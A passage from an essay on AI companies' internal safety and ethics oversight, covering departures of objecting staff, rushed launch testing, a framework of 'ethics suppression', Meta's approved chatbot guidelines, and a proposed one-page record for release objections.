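Several of the people who objected at Google later left or lost influence. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its Ethical AI team, left in December 2020 and February 2021 respectively. Gebru said Google had fired her after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google said it had fired Mitchell for breaking its data security rules. Two years later, according to Bloomberg's sources, staff who worked on the ethics and safety of new products were told not to get in the way of generative AI tools.

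Some people leave because a company no longer has a place for their work. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for more advanced AI, testified in the Musk trial that the company told her at the end of 2024 it was dissolving her team. She could have looked for another job inside OpenAI, but saw none that would let her continue the work. When objectors resign, the people who remain will on average be more comfortable with the company's pace.

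People find it harder to object to a launch when its date already seems settled. In 2024, OpenAI invited employees to a party for GPT-4o before the model's safety tests had begun, according to a Washington Post story carried by the Sun Journal. The people who described the rushed testing spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation.

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 said colleagues would now be afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers speak out, took the disputed dismissals as a sign that self-policing is dangerous in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026).

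A fall in objections is hard to interpret from outside a company, and often from inside it too. If objections fall from 100 a year to 40, the company's models may have improved or its staff may have given up on objecting. An anonymous survey could ask whether employees had held back a concern in the past year and why. If objections fall but the number of incidents stays the same, it is more likely that staff are afraid to object or think objecting is pointless.

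### Ethics suppression at four companies

Victor Frimpong's *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* uses the term "ethics suppression" for failures like these, in which a company has formal ethical oversight that has little effect on its decisions. This differs from ethics washing, in which a company adopts ethical language mainly to look responsible. In Frimpong's account, the company's commitments may be sincere, but competition weakens them through five mechanisms.

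| Mechanism | What happens | A similar case |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced escalation capacity | Reviewers can advise but can't delay a launch | The two Bard reviewers |
| Temporal compression | Shorter schedules leave time only for the procedure | GPT-4o's tests in 2024 |
| Strategic prioritisation | Speed and market position come before ethical concerns | Microsoft's launch of Bing |
| Organisational fragmentation | Overlapping departments leave nobody clearly accountable | The split between Microsoft and OpenAI |
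| Visibility without authority | Public commitments are strong but internal influence is weak | The joint board and the India test |

The cases in the last column come from other reporting. Frimpong studied Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and his account of Google focuses on Gebru, Mitchell and later changes to the company's teams. He thinks Google weakened its oversight by dividing it among engineering, policy, legal, product and research staff.

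The researcher used only public documents, such as company policies, statements, journalism and academic papers. He interviewed nobody, coded all the material himself, and acknowledges that another researcher might have emphasised different events. Disputes that became scandals also appear in public documents far more often than disputes that a reviewer won.

The choice of companies limits the conclusions further. Frimpong selected only companies that faced strong competition and already had a documented controversy. Without a company under little competitive pressure for comparison, he can't show that competition was the cause. He found much less visible conflict at Microsoft, yet he treats the company as evidence that mature governance remains at risk. He may be right, but less visible conflict could equally mean that Microsoft's reviewers had real influence. His five mechanisms are more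 useful as a checklist for examining a company than as proof of how often they occur.

### Whether informality is to blame

Frimpong's mechanisms can all operate in formal disputes too. For example, a reviewer without authority can lose an argument as easily in a meeting with minutes as in an informal conversation.

Formal review can also fail, and Meta's rules for its chatbots are the clearest example. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages on what the company's AI products could say. It allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Meta confirmed it was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman said the passages were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and admitted that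 the company had enforced its rules inconsistently.

The formal approval did not prevent the failure, and it's unclear why, because the signatures don't show which pages anyone read. The people who signed may have read the passages and agreed with them, or each may have checked the parts closest to their own job and trusted colleagues to check the rest. Someone who spent an hour on such a document would have had about 18 seconds per page.

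Challenger is also evidence that more procedure would not be enough. NASA held formal reviews before every flight, had written criteria and documented each waiver. Vaughan found that those involved mostly followed the rules as they understood them. The formal process recorded the rising damage but also helped make it look acceptable, because each review cited earlier approvals. Google's Green Lane was also a planned change to a procedure.

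Informal talk also has advantages. Murati discovered the problem with the GPT-4 Turbo exemption by asking a lawyer, which took far less time than convening a committee. Before GPT-4o's April 2025 update, some testers thought the model felt slightly off, noticing something that OpenAI's measurements had missed. People often sense a problem before they can prove it, and a form that requires evidence can discourage them from mentioning it.

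Formal procedures also take time. Suppose a company has 2,000 disagreements a year about its models, and a formal decision on each takes four people three hours. That is 24,000 hours, or about 12 people working full time. Using the procedure only for the 50 disagreements that could change a release would take 600 hours. People who have to fill in forms for trivial disputes also learn to do it without thinking. Deng and colleagues ask regulators to favour substantive accountability over procedural compliance for a similar reason.

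The known cases can't show which approach fails more often. When an informal conversation fixes a problem, it leaves nothing for a journalist to find. An informal mistake usually comes to light only if a participant talks about it, whereas a formal one like Meta's leaves a document that someone can leak.

Informality probably made the India, GPT-4 Turbo and Bard disputes worse in a more limited way. In each, someone later in the process had to rely on an account of events from a person who may have wanted the launch. A written original would have let them check that account. It would have helped much less with Bing, where Microsoft had reportedly received the warning and launched anyway, or with Meta, whose senior staff had the text.

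### What a minimal record would contain

A company can get most of the benefit of formality from a single page, written only when someone with relevant knowledge objects to a release or when a product skips a required check. The page would contain:

- the exact version of the model, the date and the decision in question
- the objection in the objector's own words, which nobody else may edit
- the evidence that each side relied on, including what they didn't have time to test
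- the name of the person who decided, the source of their authority and their reason
- any exception to the usual rules, with the signature of whoever granted it and the date it expires
- a date or event that will reopen the question

Later comments go underneath with a name and a time. Someone outside the product team keeps the pages and tells the board every quarter how many exceptions were made, so that directors can see a trend even if each exception looked reasonable.

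| Failure | What the record would change | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A skipped review | Hearsay would no longer count as an exemption | Someone with authority signs a bad exemption, or nobody starts a record |
| A rewritten assessment | The decider would see the original and the changes | The reviewer softens the first draft under pressure |
| Routine exceptions | Directors would see the number rising | They accept each one, as NASA did |
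| Shared responsibility | One person would have to give a reason | The company names someone with no real power to refuse |
| Silent staff | An objector would know that her words had reached the decider | She still says nothing, because she fears the consequences |

The record could make the last problem worse. An employee may be willing to tell her manager that a launch seems rushed, but unwilling to sign a statement that could be read aloud in court. During the Musk trial, lawyers produced a 2023 text message from Murati to Altman, "Sam this is very bad", and it became an internet joke. Company lawyers who remember that may advise staff to write as little as possible.

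A company can reduce this risk by letting a trusted colleague enter an objection without naming its source, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's surrogates do for dissenting experts. It can also require the page only once the dispute affects a release, so that ordinary conversation goes unrecorded. Even with both measures, the page could still be used in a lawsuit, so an executive who overrules a warning would have to sign a reason that people harmed by the product might later read. That gives some executives a reason to take the warning seriously and others a reason to make sure nobody writes it down.
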